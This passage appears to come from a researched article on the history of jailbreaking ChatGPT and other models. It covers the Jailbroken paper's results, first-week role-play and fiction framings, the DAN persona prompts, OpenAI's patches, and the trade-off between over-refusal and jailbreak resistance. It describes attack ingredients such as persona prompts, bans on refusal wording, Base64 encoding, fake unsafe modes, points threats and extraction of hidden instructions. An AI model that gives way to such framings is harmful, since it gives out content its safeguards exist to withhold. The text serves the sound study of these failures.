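| Run of unrelated requests | 44% | 47% |
| Persona prompt that worked best on GPT-4 | 75% | 0% |
| Combination that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

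The last row is for an attacker who can try 28 attacks on each request and needs only one to work. But on GPT-4, the best combination alone did nearly as well. It used techniques that exploit both causes, including a required opening, Base64 and a ban on the wording of refusals.

The results also held on 317 new requests generated by GPT-4, all of which both models refused when asked plainly. The same combination worked on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

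Claude v1.3 refused nearly all the persona prompts, probably because Anthropic had trained it against harmful role-play. It also over-refused, rejecting a harmless question when a persona prompt surrounded it. Other attacks still worked, so *Jailbroken* concludes that training against known attacks is not enough.

None of these models is the version of ChatGPT released in November 2022. The causes the paper identifies probably apply to that version too, because OpenAI trained it in much the same way, but the percentages may not.

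### Why a larger model would not be enough

*Jailbroken* argues that making models larger would not remove either cause. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards. InstructGPT's training penalized drifting from the starting model and rewarded predicting ordinary text, so refusing harmful requests always competed with other aims. Wei and colleagues thought a full solution might require bringing human values into the first stage of training. The reweighting formula for preference training partly supports them, because it implies that such training can make a harmful answer very rare but not impossible.

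Mismatched generalization could get worse as models grow, because every new ability is another kind of input for refusal training to cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode most of the Base64 requests and gave forbidden answers to only 3% of them, against 34% for the larger GPT-4. But the persona prompt that worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 worked on 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had given GPT-4 extensive safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

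Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it, and human labellers may miss the request too.

Anthropic's 2026 safeguards suggest that this is too strict. The classifiers that guard Fable 5 are smaller than the model, and they compensate by blocking any request that doesn't look very clearly safe. In principle, such a filter doesn't have to understand every disguise, though it will refuse many legitimate users. According to Anthropic, researchers at a US government testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. By 30 June no one had found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company still thought it "probably impossible" to make any model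 fully robust, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that jailbreaks are inherent in current training methods.

### Later evidence on the two causes

Wei and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4 or Claude, so their evidence for the causes was indirect. Later work on open models supports parts of their account. Zhao and colleagues found that a jailbreak can suppress a refusal while the network still represents the request as harmful, as one would expect from competing objectives. Qi and colleagues confirmed that a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

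But Qi and colleagues' remedy complicates the explanation. If just 256 training examples could nearly stop a model from continuing a harmful opening, part of the apparent conflict between objectives may be a gap in the refusal training, which is closer to mismatched generalization.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* claims to confirm mismatched generalization with successful combinations of techniques that fail individually. That fits the success of combinations in 2023, but adding techniques can also increase the pressure to comply, so the result alone would not show which cause was responsible. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and says researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail.

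A jailbreak may also work because the model mistakes who wrote the text. In a paper that Willison (2026) reviewed in June, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge where text comes from partly by its style. If a user writes in the style of the model's private reasoning, the model may treat the text as its own, which the researchers call role confusion. When they reworded such text but kept its meaning, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 61% to 10%. They see role confusion as a central difficulty in stopping prompt injection. It also makes some jailbreaks work, so the two attacks that Willison distinguished in 2022 may share a cause.

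## Role-play, fiction and hypotheticals in the first week

In ChatGPT's first week, people got around its refusals mostly by guessing at wordings. They posted screenshots of the ones that worked and borrowed from each other. Most of them left the forbidden question largely unchanged and changed the context, for example by giving the model a role to play or asking for the answer as a story.

### From 30 November to 6 December

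Users had found several ways around ChatGPT's refusals by the end of its first day, according to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's collection of examples from Twitter. Some asked the model to act a role. Others put the request inside a piece of fiction, asked for a poem, told the chatbot it was in a special operating mode, or requested examples of how an AI should not respond. One user got an answer in "furryspeak", the babyish spelling of an online subculture, and another had the model suggest further jailbreaks. The last resort Mowshowitz listed was to "insist politely". He also saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

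On 1 December, the press noticed that role-play and fiction could get around ChatGPT's refusals. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Chatbot Can Explain Code and Write Sitcom Scripts* reproduced a report from The Verge, a technology news site, that ChatGPT declined to explain how to plan a murder or make napalm. The report said it gave out this sort of information when a user asked it to pretend to be a character in a film, or to write a script about how AI models should not respond to such questions.

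On 4 December, Willison published his game of coaxing crimes out of the chatbot. He had noticed that if a player opened with the plain request and got a refusal, the model became much harder to trick for the rest of that chat, so he made this opening a rule. To get past the refusal, he suggested asking what evil characters in a novel might do, or discussing an "opposites world" and what a truly good person would do there. Once the model had begun to comply, he could push it further, and when he asked for even more evil ideas, it suggested cannibalism.

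The next day The New York Times ran *The Brilliance and Weirdness of ChatGPT*, a column by its technology writer, Roose (2022), that the NZ Herald also carried. Roose listed three ways around the guardrails: posing a thought experiment, asking for a scene from a play, and telling the bot to disable its own safety features. He expected later releases to close these loopholes.

A blog post of 6 December, *Using one LLM to vet the work of another* (2022), described a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and a co-author, Gorman, to have a second language model screen requests before ChatGPT answered them. At about the same time, *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reported that ChatGPT had refused a direct question about breaking into a house but gave what the article called "a short course in burglary" when a character in a fragment of fiction asked the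 question.

### Which methods still worked on 5 December

On 4 and 5 December, a blogger tested the published methods for getting around ChatGPT's refusals to see which still worked. This was the closest thing to a systematic check that week. The usual test question was how to hotwire a car. When asked directly, ChatGPT warned that this is illegal and can be dangerous, and the blogger used that warning as the safe response a method had to get past.

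| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Announcing an unsafe mode in a short message | Worked on 4 December, then stopped |
| Describing a mode for improving the filter, at greater length | Worked |
| Asking for a rap, poem, hints, code, dialogue or furryspeak | Worked, but not every time |
| Answering a refusal with a reminder that the task was under way | Worked |
| Asking for the chatbot's hidden instructions | Worked in five of six tries |
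| Telling it to ignore its content filter | Worked once, after three promptings that included reminders; failed in another attempt |
| Stating something false for the model to correct | No clear benefit |

This evidence is thin, because most of the entries rest on a screenshot or two and only the one on hidden instructions has a count. That count, five successes in six tries, is compatible at the usual 95% confidence level with a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to over 99%, and none of the six tries was a request for anything harmful. Hotwiring is also a mild subject, familiar from films, so a framing that worked for it might have failed for a more dangerous one.

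A larger difficulty is chance. ChatGPT could answer the same prompt differently each time, and one reader of Mowshowitz's collection found that asking for a new answer often got past a refusal. Suppose that a framing has no effect and the request gets through 14% of the time, as in the invented example used earlier for preference training. If a thousand people try the framing once each, about 140 will have a success to post. The other 860 will have a polite refusal, which few people would bother to share. We would therefore expect a Twitter feed full of successes whether or not the framing worked.

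Still, chance probably doesn't explain most of the framings' success. The Verge, Willison and The Batch each described a plain request that failed and a framed one that succeeded. When Wei and colleagues later compared jailbreaks with altered versions of the same prompts, the content of the added instructions made a difference. The evidence from the first week isn't enough to calculate a success rate for any framing or to rank the framings.

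The same caution applies to methods that stopped working. One user copied the release-day prompts word for word a few days later and could not reproduce the results. OpenAI may have patched the model, or the user may have been unlucky. There is stronger evidence of a patch against the short prompt announcing an unsafe mode, because ChatGPT had begun to reply that it could not enter any mode other than its default one, which seems like a response to this particular trick. OpenAI had said at launch that it planned regular updates to the model, but it did not disclose what it changed that week.

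Later records make the dates even less clear. *Incident 420* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 30 November 2022 as the date when users bypassed ChatGPT's filters "with ease". But four of its 11 attached reports date from 2023, including one about DAN, a persona prompt that became famous later. An automatic classifier also labelled the incident unintentional and mainly caused by the AI, although the entry describes people bypassing the filters on purpose.

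### What each framing changed

The week's attempts fall into five rough types, though many prompts mixed them. For instance, the script about how an AI should not respond combines fiction with a safety purpose.

Asking ChatGPT to play a character changed the voice it wrote in. Its refusals came in the voice of a polite assistant, and OpenAI had listed among the model's faults that it kept restating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. A film gangster would not say that, so the usual opening of a refusal became less likely when the model was writing a gangster's lines. Later work by Qi and colleagues on open models suggests that much of the effect of refusal training lies in those opening words. Human writing also contains many villains who discuss crimes without apologizing. Requests to play a part are usually harmless, so the training that rewarded helpfulness would have favoured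 going along with them.

Anthropic's researchers had already reported a role-play attack earlier in 2022, when they got offensive text out of their own RLHF-trained model by asking it to act as a malevolent character. They found this through informal testing inside the company, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI's staff knew of such weaknesses before the launch, as they later said.

Stories, poems and raps change the kind of text the user is asking for. When a character in a story asks how to break into a house, the next line is usually another character's reply, so an answer is the natural continuation and a chatbot's disclaimer would be odd. This explanation is simpler than that of the blogger who ran the December test, who attributed a human motive to the model by suggesting that one layer of abstraction gave it "plausible deniability". Refusal training had probably also covered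 far fewer rhymed or dramatized requests than plain ones, so both of the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed may apply.

In OpenAI's launch example about Columbus, the model played along with a fiction. But its training still affected how it handled fiction. One user found that when asked for a story about a society with some particular custom, ChatGPT nearly always made the custom bad and had reformers slowly overcome it. In one of the failures in Mowshowitz's collection, the user asked for information to make sure a novel was accurate, and the model declined. Willison's request for ideas for a novel's evil characters worked. These were single attempts by different people with different questions, but the contrast makes sense. Willison asked for part of a story, while the other user asked for real information and gave the novel as a reason. Adding a reason changes little about the request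 itself, and the model can't check whether the reason is true.

Calling a question a thought experiment turns the answer from advice into speculation. Philosophy seminars and exams often ask what someone would do in an imaginary case, and students are expected to answer properly. But the steps for starting a car without a key are the same in an imaginary case as in a real one. In one exchange that Mowshowitz reprinted, the user said that the question was only a thought experiment. The model gave practical steps and then warned that the activity was dangerous and illegal, as one might expect if training had made both the cautious wording and the helpful answer likely.

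"Opposites world" goes further than an ordinary hypothetical because it reverses the meaning of good behaviour. The user can ask how a virtuous person behaves, which sounds like something an assistant should discuss, and get a list of crimes.

Announcing a change of mode relies on a different habit of human writing. Software has modes and settings, and manuals explain how to switch them on. ChatGPT's hidden instructions looked like a list of such settings. Users who got the chatbot to recite them found ordinary text that gave the date and said web browsing was disabled. Some then told it that browsing was enabled. It still had no internet connection, but it stopped saying it couldn't look things up and made up the results.

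The unsafe modes were imaginary in the same way, because typing that a safeguard was off did not turn it off. The claim became part of the text that the network had to continue, and a plausible continuation was whatever a machine in that mode would write. The 2026 work on role confusion suggests why this might succeed, since models rely partly on style to distinguish the developer's text from the user's. The December blogger guessed that the longer description of a mode still worked because its length made the model more likely to switch or confused the filter, but had tested neither idea.

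Claiming a safety purpose changes which answer counts as helpful. The user says that researchers need examples of bad output to make models safer, and asks for some. By this reasoning, a worse answer is more useful, and a refusal would obstruct safety work. The claim is hard to dismiss because it is sometimes true, as in Ouyang and colleagues' example of someone who needs offensive sentences to train a detector. A user in Mowshowitz's collection used this pretext to ask the model for jailbreaks.

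### Persistence and the effect of earlier messages

Some methods in the December test did not use a framing. In one, the reminder, the user proposed a task, was refused, and then told the model to remember that they were already doing the task. The model then complied. The model continues the text of the chat so far, so a reminder can make the task look already agreed on. A refusal also becomes part of that text, which may be why Willison's opening rule made his game harder.

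The first week's reports are harder to interpret when someone tried several framings in one conversation, because the attempts were not independent. The first refusal could have made the next attempts fail, and a late success may have owed more to earlier messages than to the final wording. The blogger's one success with telling ChatGPT to ignore its filter came after reminders, and the blogger sensibly credited the reminders.

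Stating something false was meant to make the model correct the user and so reveal what it would refuse to say if asked. When the blogger tried this on a technical question about uranium, the false statement drew out a term that the plain question had not. The trick would have looked like a success if the blogger had not also asked about the term directly, which gave the same information in what seemed to be more detail, though only someone who already knew the term could ask that way.

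People also did little to check whether the answers were any good. One reader thought the published instructions for hotwiring and making a firebomb sounded like they came from someone who had only seen these things done in films.

### Verse as a framing in 2025

Three years later, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested verse on 25 commercial and open models. Each attack was a single message, so neither reminders nor a gradual build-up could have helped. Poems that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time on average, and existing harmful prompts turned into verse with a standard instruction succeeded about 43% of the time. Both rates were well above those for prose prompts. The attacks worked across several kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking and manipulation.

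The lower figure deserves more weight. The researchers curated the hand-written poems and may have ended up with unusually effective ones. Automatic conversion reduces that risk, and the comparison with prose prompts is a control that the first week's screenshots lacked. Success rates also varied widely between providers, exceeding 90% for some, so others must have resisted better than the average suggests.

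A 2025 follow-up, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, noted that the poetry study had not yet been peer reviewed. It described the result as confirming Wei and colleagues' argument, because safeguards had again failed to recognize harmful intent in a style unlike ordinary instructions.

That is mismatched generalization. In the 2025 study the request itself was in verse, whereas users in the first week of ChatGPT mostly asked in plain prose for a poem about something forbidden. A safeguard that looks for harmful questions is more likely to catch the older version, because the question is stated openly. The 2025 results therefore show that an unusual style could still get a request past many models' training, but not that the tricks of December 2022 still worked. The study was also too early to include any model released in 2026.

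### The assistant as one character among many

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the assistant is better understood as a character that training has made the default, which may explain why role-play worked. Users in the first week often talked instead as if the polite assistant were a mask and the right prompt would reveal the real ChatGPT underneath.

The study, from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, linked the default assistant to one direction in a network's internal state, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. A model's position along this direction appears to reflect how much it is behaving like the assistant. The direction also seems to encode traits of the character types the assistant draws on.

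The researchers found the model's position "somewhat fragile", and deliberate prompting could move it away from the assistant's end of the axis. This fits the idea that assigning the model a character moves it away from the default persona, whose habits include refusing. It doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the 2022 ChatGPT, whose internal state outsiders could not examine. Leaving the default persona also doesn't have to produce a harmful answer, since a model could presumably play a pirate and still decline to explain how to make a bomb.

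Models could also drift away from the assistant persona during some kinds of natural conversation, even when nobody was trying to cause it. Blocking every known role-play prompt would therefore not solve the whole problem.

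## The "Do Anything Now" prompts

The best-known persona prompt of ChatGPT's first months was an instruction to play DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a second AI with no rules to follow. A 22-year-old college student posted it on Reddit in mid-December 2022 under the name walkerspider. He gave The Washington Post only his first name, Walker (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023). His post rose to the top of Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and others began writing their own versions.

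Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits a different user with the first DAN guide, dated 15 December. Crediting Walker is safer because both The Washington Post and Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, interviewed him about DAN. He told Getahun that he had spent about an hour and a half testing the wording. Other users were making "evil" versions of ChatGPT, and he wanted a neutral one without the restrictions, some of which he thought were blocking harmless content.

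Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* reproduced an early exchange in which Walker asked for the date and time. In its usual voice, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't give them. As DAN, it gave 12:32 pm on 14 December 2022 and claimed it could access any information it wanted. The date was probably about right, since it is one day before Know Your Meme's date for the first guide, although Kotaku thought it was wrong. ChatGPT's hidden instructions included the current date, so the model may have copied the date from there and made up the time. If it did, the ordinary answer was wrong to say that ChatGPT couldn't give the date.

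### What the later versions added

Walker's prompt was about 160 words long. It described a character free of the usual rules for AI, barred the model from saying it couldn't do something, and called for two answers to each question, one as ChatGPT and one as DAN. If the model broke character, the user would tell it to return to the role.

Know Your Meme dates DAN 2.0 to 16 December and DAN 3.0 to 9 January. DAN 5.0, by a Reddit user called SessionGloomy, appeared on 4 February and made the persona famous outside the forum. It was about twice as long as Walker's prompt and named OpenAI's content policy among the rules to ignore. It also added a game in which the character started with 35 points, lost four for each refusal, and would cease to exist when the points ran out at the ninth refusal. The points existed only as words in the chat, and users could not shut the model down.

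The copy of DAN 5.0 that Gorrell printed in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* called for DAN's answer without the ordinary one beside it. Two more versions, DAN 6.0 and SAM ("Simple DAN"), followed on 7 February, according to Vice. So at least one author was trying to simplify the prompt while others made it longer.

Only one of these ingredients has decent evidence behind it. Walker's rule against replying "I can't" is a looser version of the ban on refusal wording, which Wei and colleagues found could work on GPT-4 by itself. Their best persona prompt also succeeded, which suggests that a character can help too, but that prompt also included long instructions.

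The double answer may have helped by letting the model write its usual refusal first and then continue under another name. Qi and colleagues found that refusal training mostly affects the opening of an answer, which makes this plausible. Gorrell reprinted an older prompt that also put a lecture about the content policy before the answer. But nobody seems to have tested the format separately, and DAN 5.0 apparently didn't use it.

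The points penalty got the most attention. SessionGloomy claimed that it scared the model into submission, and The Washington Post reported that many other users had seen ChatGPT return to the character to avoid losing points. The Post's explanation was that ChatGPT produces plausible text, and a plausible response to a death threat is to act afraid and comply. This explains the frightened tone better than the compliance, since Gorrell got ChatGPT to write as if it were afraid but still couldn't get it to break the content policy. In the December tests of other jailbreaks, a plain reminder that a task was under way had also got past refusals. The points may therefore have worked only as a reminder, which could be tested by running the same prompt without the threat.

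### What journalists got out of it

CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) asked ChatGPT for three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model and for a violent haiku. ChatGPT declined both requests as itself but fulfilled them as DAN. It refused when the reporter asked for more violence, and after a few questions its ordinary refusals returned. CNBC concluded that the prompt worked "sporadically at best" and found similar complaints on Reddit.

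Motherboard, Vice's technology section, got ChatGPT to play DAN but not to break the rules. The model refused to write the worst word DAN knew. When the reporter asked for a government secret, it replied that it had no access to classified information. That reply was accurate, so it shouldn't count as a failed jailbreak. Gorrell asked for help stealing sweets from a petrol station and got none, even with the reminders that other users recommended. He estimated that for every Reddit comment claiming success with DAN 5.0, two reported failure.

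Fast Company's *Computer scientists claim to have discovered 'unlimited' ways to jailbreak ChatGPT* describes a more successful attempt that February. The Lifeboat Foundation's copy of the article lists a poem praising Vladimir Putin, an attempt to raise funds for the National Rifle Association and a claim that the evidence for a flat Earth was "overwhelming".

Each outlet made only a handful of requests, most of them mild. It isn't always clear that DAN was needed. Gorrell pointed out that other users had got ChatGPT to write poems admiring Trump, so CNBC might have got an answer about him by rewording the question or asking again. The prompt asks for contrasting answers from ChatGPT and DAN, and the model may exaggerate both to supply the contrast, so the ChatGPT answer isn't a reliable control.

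Much of what ChatGPT wrote as DAN was false or made up. It told Walker and other users that the CIA had killed John F. Kennedy, and that machines would escape human control on 21 December 2045, at 11:11 a.m. Kotaku reported an answer claiming that a secret society had created a virus to control the population. DAN 5.0's author posted another that said the Earth looks purple from space.

Walker's prompt allowed the character to present unverified information, and DAN 5.0 directly told the model to make information up. Users apparently often mistook the results for ChatGPT's suppressed opinions. The newsletter Garbage Day noticed enthusiasts hoping that a jailbreak would reveal some objective truth, and DAN 6.0's author told Motherboard that he used the persona to expose ChatGPT's political biases. A model can have such biases, but answers from a character told to invent things are poor evidence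 of them.

### Four versions on the same model

The best figures on DAN come from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote 40 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, five in each of eight subjects. They asked the model each question five times with every version of the prompt, for 200 attempts per version, and judged by hand whether the answers broke the policy.

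The tested models answered every prompt about political campaigning and high-risk government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. Those two subjects account for 50 of the 200 attempts, and the last column excludes them.

| Version | Date recorded for the prompt | Successes in 200 attempts | Successes in the 150 attempts on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 (47%) | 43 (29%) |
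| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 (98%) | 146 (97%) |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 (99%) | 147 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 (100%) | 150 (100%) |

The gap between DAN 5.0 and the other three is far too large to be chance, even counting five repeats of a question as one observation. The differences among those three are too small to mean much.

The dates in the table belong to the prompts, not the tests, which all come from one experiment on prompts that the researchers had gathered by 27 April. People can't have written the prompts on those dates, because journalists were trying DAN 5.0 three weeks before 25 February. The dates may be when someone added the prompts to the website where the researchers found them. The table therefore compares four prompts on one model, which the paper doesn't name, and can't show how well any of them worked as the model changed.

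Liu and colleagues nevertheless believe DAN 5.0 scored low because OpenAI had noticed the older patterns and begun to ban them. That may be right, but DAN 7.0 could also have been a better prompt from the start, and the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. Someone would have had to run the same 200 attempts with DAN 5.0 in early February to do that.

The high scores are harder to square with a ban. DAN 7.0 and 8.6 still worked almost every time two months after their recorded dates. If OpenAI was blocking the versions one after another, it had not yet reached 7.0 on the model in the test. (The researchers appear to have used the API, so this doesn't rule out extra protection on the ChatGPT page.)

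### Did each version answer a patch?

The Washington Post reported that within days of Walker's post, some users found his prompt no longer worked, for example on questions about covid-19, and suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the result under a new number. The story is usually told as Vice told it, as "something like an arms race" in which users wrote a new version each time OpenAI caught up. But the Post reported OpenAI's part only as a suspicion, and OpenAI declined to comment to either publication.

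Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT weekly. In March, Willison (2023) quoted a report in MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's researchers were using adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. OpenAI therefore had the means and the motive to stop DAN, but neither report connects a particular update to a particular version of the prompt.

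To establish the connection, someone would need to have sent the same prompt and question many times, in a fresh chat each time, before and after a dated change to the model. If the connection is real, the success rate should drop after the change, and by more than it does for unrelated jailbreaks. The next DAN should also succeed on the changed model where the old one fails. The press reports describe only scattered failures, mostly without a count of attempts.

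Random variation could produce many of those failures. Suppose that a prompt works 29% of the time, as DAN 5.0 did on the restricted subjects in Liu and colleagues' test, and that the rate is the same for every question. A user who tries it three times has a 36% chance of three failures in a row, and may well conclude that OpenAI has patched it. If the user then makes five small edits that have no effect and tries each once, there is an 82% chance that at least one will seem to work. Users who change the wording until the prompt works, then post it as a new version, could therefore be sharing edits that made no difference.

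Some failures also had causes in the prompt or the conversation, so an update isn't needed to explain them. Know Your Meme records that one author blamed words such as "inappropriate" in the prompt for making ChatGPT drop the character. In CNBC's test, the persona wore off within a single chat while the reporter was asking for more violence.

OpenAI may also have been testing different versions of the model on different users without announcing it, as web companies often do. Two people could then have had opposite results with the same prompt on the same day. This would be a real change by OpenAI, though not necessarily one aimed at DAN. This is a guess, since the press coverage contains no evidence of such tests.

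Posters also had their own reasons for writing new versions. SessionGloomy told Getahun that making DAN 5.0 was fun, and partly a way to see how popular the post would be "in comparison to the other DAN makers posts". SessionGloomy also joked that users were using up version numbers too quickly and proposed calling the next one DAN 5.5. Because people were competing for attention, a higher number didn't necessarily mean that the previous version had stopped working. DAN 9.0 can hardly have been necessary if 8.6 worked as well as it did in Liu and colleagues' test.

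The pace of the releases supports the same conclusion. DAN 6.0 came three days after 5.0, and DAN 2.0 perhaps one or two days after Walker's original. Weekly model updates couldn't have prompted every new version, although OpenAI could have changed its filters or hidden instructions more often. By 6 February some users were wondering whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to resist the name DAN. They could have checked by changing only the name and counting the results.

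OpenAI probably made some DAN prompts less effective, given its adversarial training and the weakness of DAN 5.0 by the spring. But the idea that it patched each version in turn is mostly something users read into their own numbering.

### DAN after GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and said it had stronger restrictions than earlier models. BetaNews' *ChatGPT is easily abused* described two DAN variants that still worked on it that April. Alex Albert, a student who collected jailbreaks, had to write a completely new prompt, partly in code, to get hacking instructions. Henrique Pereira, a software developer, used a variation with a persona called WAN to make a file that would attack weaknesses in his own application.

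The idea still worked after the change of model, but the old wording did not always. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, found that a related prompt casting the chatbot as an evil confidant seemed to work on GPT-4 only occasionally. The reports of success come from people who kept trying until something worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often DAN worked on GPT-4. Fast Company's later article repeated claims on Reddit that DAN still worked in mid-2023, also without counting how often it did.

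In March 2024 the name spread on TikTok, where people posted videos of themselves flirting with a voice version of ChatGPT that they called Dan. Know Your Meme traces this character to DAN 5.0. The videos are little evidence that the old prompt still worked as a jailbreak, because it is easier to get a chatbot to flirt than to give an answer its developer has ruled out.

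## What OpenAI changed between December 2022 and March 2023

When a DAN prompt stopped working, users usually assumed that OpenAI had patched it. A patch is any change to the model, its hidden instructions or its filters that stops a known jailbreak. OpenAI published a list of updates to ChatGPT during these months, but no entry mentions jailbreaks, and in the earliest one OpenAI announced that the chatbot would refuse less often.

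### Filters, hidden instructions and retraining

Patching the moderation filter may be the fastest fix, since blocking an exact phrase might take minutes. Training a classifier to recognize a new kind of request takes longer because someone has to collect and label examples. The updated filter then covers every model whose text passes through it and doesn't change the chatbot's other answers. But it will also block some harmless text that looks similar, such as a news article quoting a DAN prompt, and it may miss the same request written in verse or encoded in Base64.

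Changing the hidden instructions is probably quicker than training anything. A new sentence telling the model that it has no special modes applies to every new conversation as soon as OpenAI adds it. But the model processes that sentence as text, along with everything the user types, and the user can contradict it. In the first week, people got around the instruction that turned browsing off by claiming that it was on. The new sentence also goes into conversations that have nothing to do with jailbreaks, where it may change the answers, and it doesn't apply when programmers use the API and write their own instructions.

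Retraining usually takes longest. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that developers never repeat the first stage of training, which takes months for the largest models, but fine-tune regularly because it is much cheaper. Much of the delay probably comes from checking that the new version hasn't got worse at something else. Retraining can usefully affect responses to wordings that weren't in the training data, but the model may also start refusing harmless requests or answer differently on unrelated subjects.

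Someone whose jailbreak fails can rarely tell which kind of patch stopped it, or whether there was one. In early December, ChatGPT began replying that it could enter only its default mode. The model generated this refusal itself, so a filter alone probably didn't cause it, but new hidden instructions or new training could have.

### The release notes

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* contain six entries from the launch up to the arrival of GPT-4:

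| Date | Changes to the model | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | Better general performance; "now less likely to refuse to answer questions" | Saved conversations; trial of a daily message limit |
| 9 January 2023 | Better on a wide range of topics; more factual | Button to stop an answer |
| 30 January | More factual; better at mathematics | None listed |
| 9 February | Faster version, Turbo, available to paying subscribers | Menu for choosing a version |
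| 13 February | Free version adjusted to serve more users; Turbo becomes the subscribers' default | Subscriptions on sale internationally |
| 14 March | GPT-4 available to subscribers; no change for free accounts | Limit on GPT-4 use that varies with demand |

The notes begin two weeks after the launch, so they don't cover the days when users first saw tricks stop working. They are probably incomplete after that too, because Murati's weekly updates would have come to about 15 by 14 March, far more than OpenAI listed. So the company could have patched many jailbreaks without announcing it.

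The 15 December entry fits poorly with the usual story about DAN. Walker posted his prompt at almost the same time, and within days users suspected that OpenAI had closed the loophole. But the only change to the model that OpenAI announced in those days made refusals less common. The same update could have made the model refuse DAN more often and ordinary questions less often, but the notes record only the reduction in refusals. They give no figures and don't distinguish between harmless questions that ChatGPT had wrongly refused and requests it was supposed to refuse.

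The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) suggested that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on feedback from its first users. Altman had announced such fine-tuning in early December and predicted a "significant improvement". With the December update, OpenAI also put some users in a trial group with a daily message limit, which they could extend by giving feedback.

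In that trial, OpenAI was already treating groups of users differently, at least in their message limits. From 9 February, people were also using different versions of the model. Subscribers could choose Turbo, which became their default four days later, and free users had a version adjusted to cope with demand. DAN 5.0 had appeared on 4 February, so some of the conflicting reports about it may have come from people using different models. The ChatGPT page showed a version label at the bottom, so users who recorded it with each attempt could have noticed a change of model. However, OpenAI may not have changed the label when it altered only a filter.

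### How OpenAI trained the model against attacks

OpenAI's researchers were working to counter jailbreaks during these months, though the release notes didn't mention it. According to an early March MIT Technology Review article that Willison quotes, they used adversarial training, in which one chatbot wrote text meant to make another break its rules. The successful attacks became training data.

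In the earlier invented example of preference training, an unfamiliar framing cut the refusal rate from 86% to 23%. Training on enough attacks in that framing, labelled as requests to refuse, could bring the rate back to 86%. It would not necessarily raise the refusal rate for the next unfamiliar framing.

An attacking chatbot can write many more attack prompts than a team of people can, and it can start again after each round of training. But it may keep producing variations of the same few tricks, and training against those would leave a defence as narrow as Claude v1.3's defence against persona prompts.

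### The February post on ChatGPT's behaviour

On 16 February, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a longer explanation of how it decided what ChatGPT should do. It dealt mainly with complaints about political bias and offensive answers, and did not mention jailbreaks. It described human reviewers who rated possible answers under written guidelines, which ranged from specific instructions, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to broad ones, such as avoiding positions on controversial topics. OpenAI's staff met the reviewers every week to answer questions and clarify the rules.

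OpenAI explained that it couldn't predict everything users would type, so it wrote guidelines for a few categories and relied on the model to generalize from the reviewers' ratings. Jailbreaks exploit failures of this generalization, though OpenAI didn't mention this. It admitted that ChatGPT refused some requests it shouldn't have and failed to refuse others it should have, and believed it could improve on both.

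OpenAI also planned to let users customize ChatGPT within limits, even where this produced answers that the company strongly disagreed with. Such settings could make some jailbreaks unnecessary, since many people used DAN for political opinions or crude jokes that OpenAI might have decided to allow, but they wouldn't help someone who wanted an answer outside the limits.

### Why the two goals conflict

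The simplest way to make a model resist jailbreaks is to make it refuse more of everything. Suppose OpenAI raises the score for refusing by 0.5 on every request, with β at 0.5 as in the earlier example. The reweighting formula then multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. If the model used to refuse a jailbreak 23% of the time, it would now refuse it 45% of the time. But if it used to refuse a harmless question that sounds alarming 5% of the time, it would now refuse that question 12.5% of the time.

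Harmless users also far outnumber people attempting jailbreaks. If people ask 20 harmless questions for every jailbreak attempt, then for every 1,000 attempts the change stops about 220 more jailbreaks but makes ChatGPT refuse about 1,500 more harmless questions. If OpenAI instead lowered the score for refusing in order to please harmless users, as it may have done in December, ChatGPT would refuse fewer harmless questions but more jailbreaks would succeed. These numbers are invented, but the same conflict would arise with roughly similar ones.

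A model that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately can refuse more of the harmful ones and fewer of the harmless ones. For plain requests, this mostly requires better training examples. Jailbreaks are harder to distinguish because their writers deliberately include features of harmless requests, such as a story, a character or a claim to be doing safety research. A model that learns to treat those features as signs of harm will also refuse some novelists and researchers.

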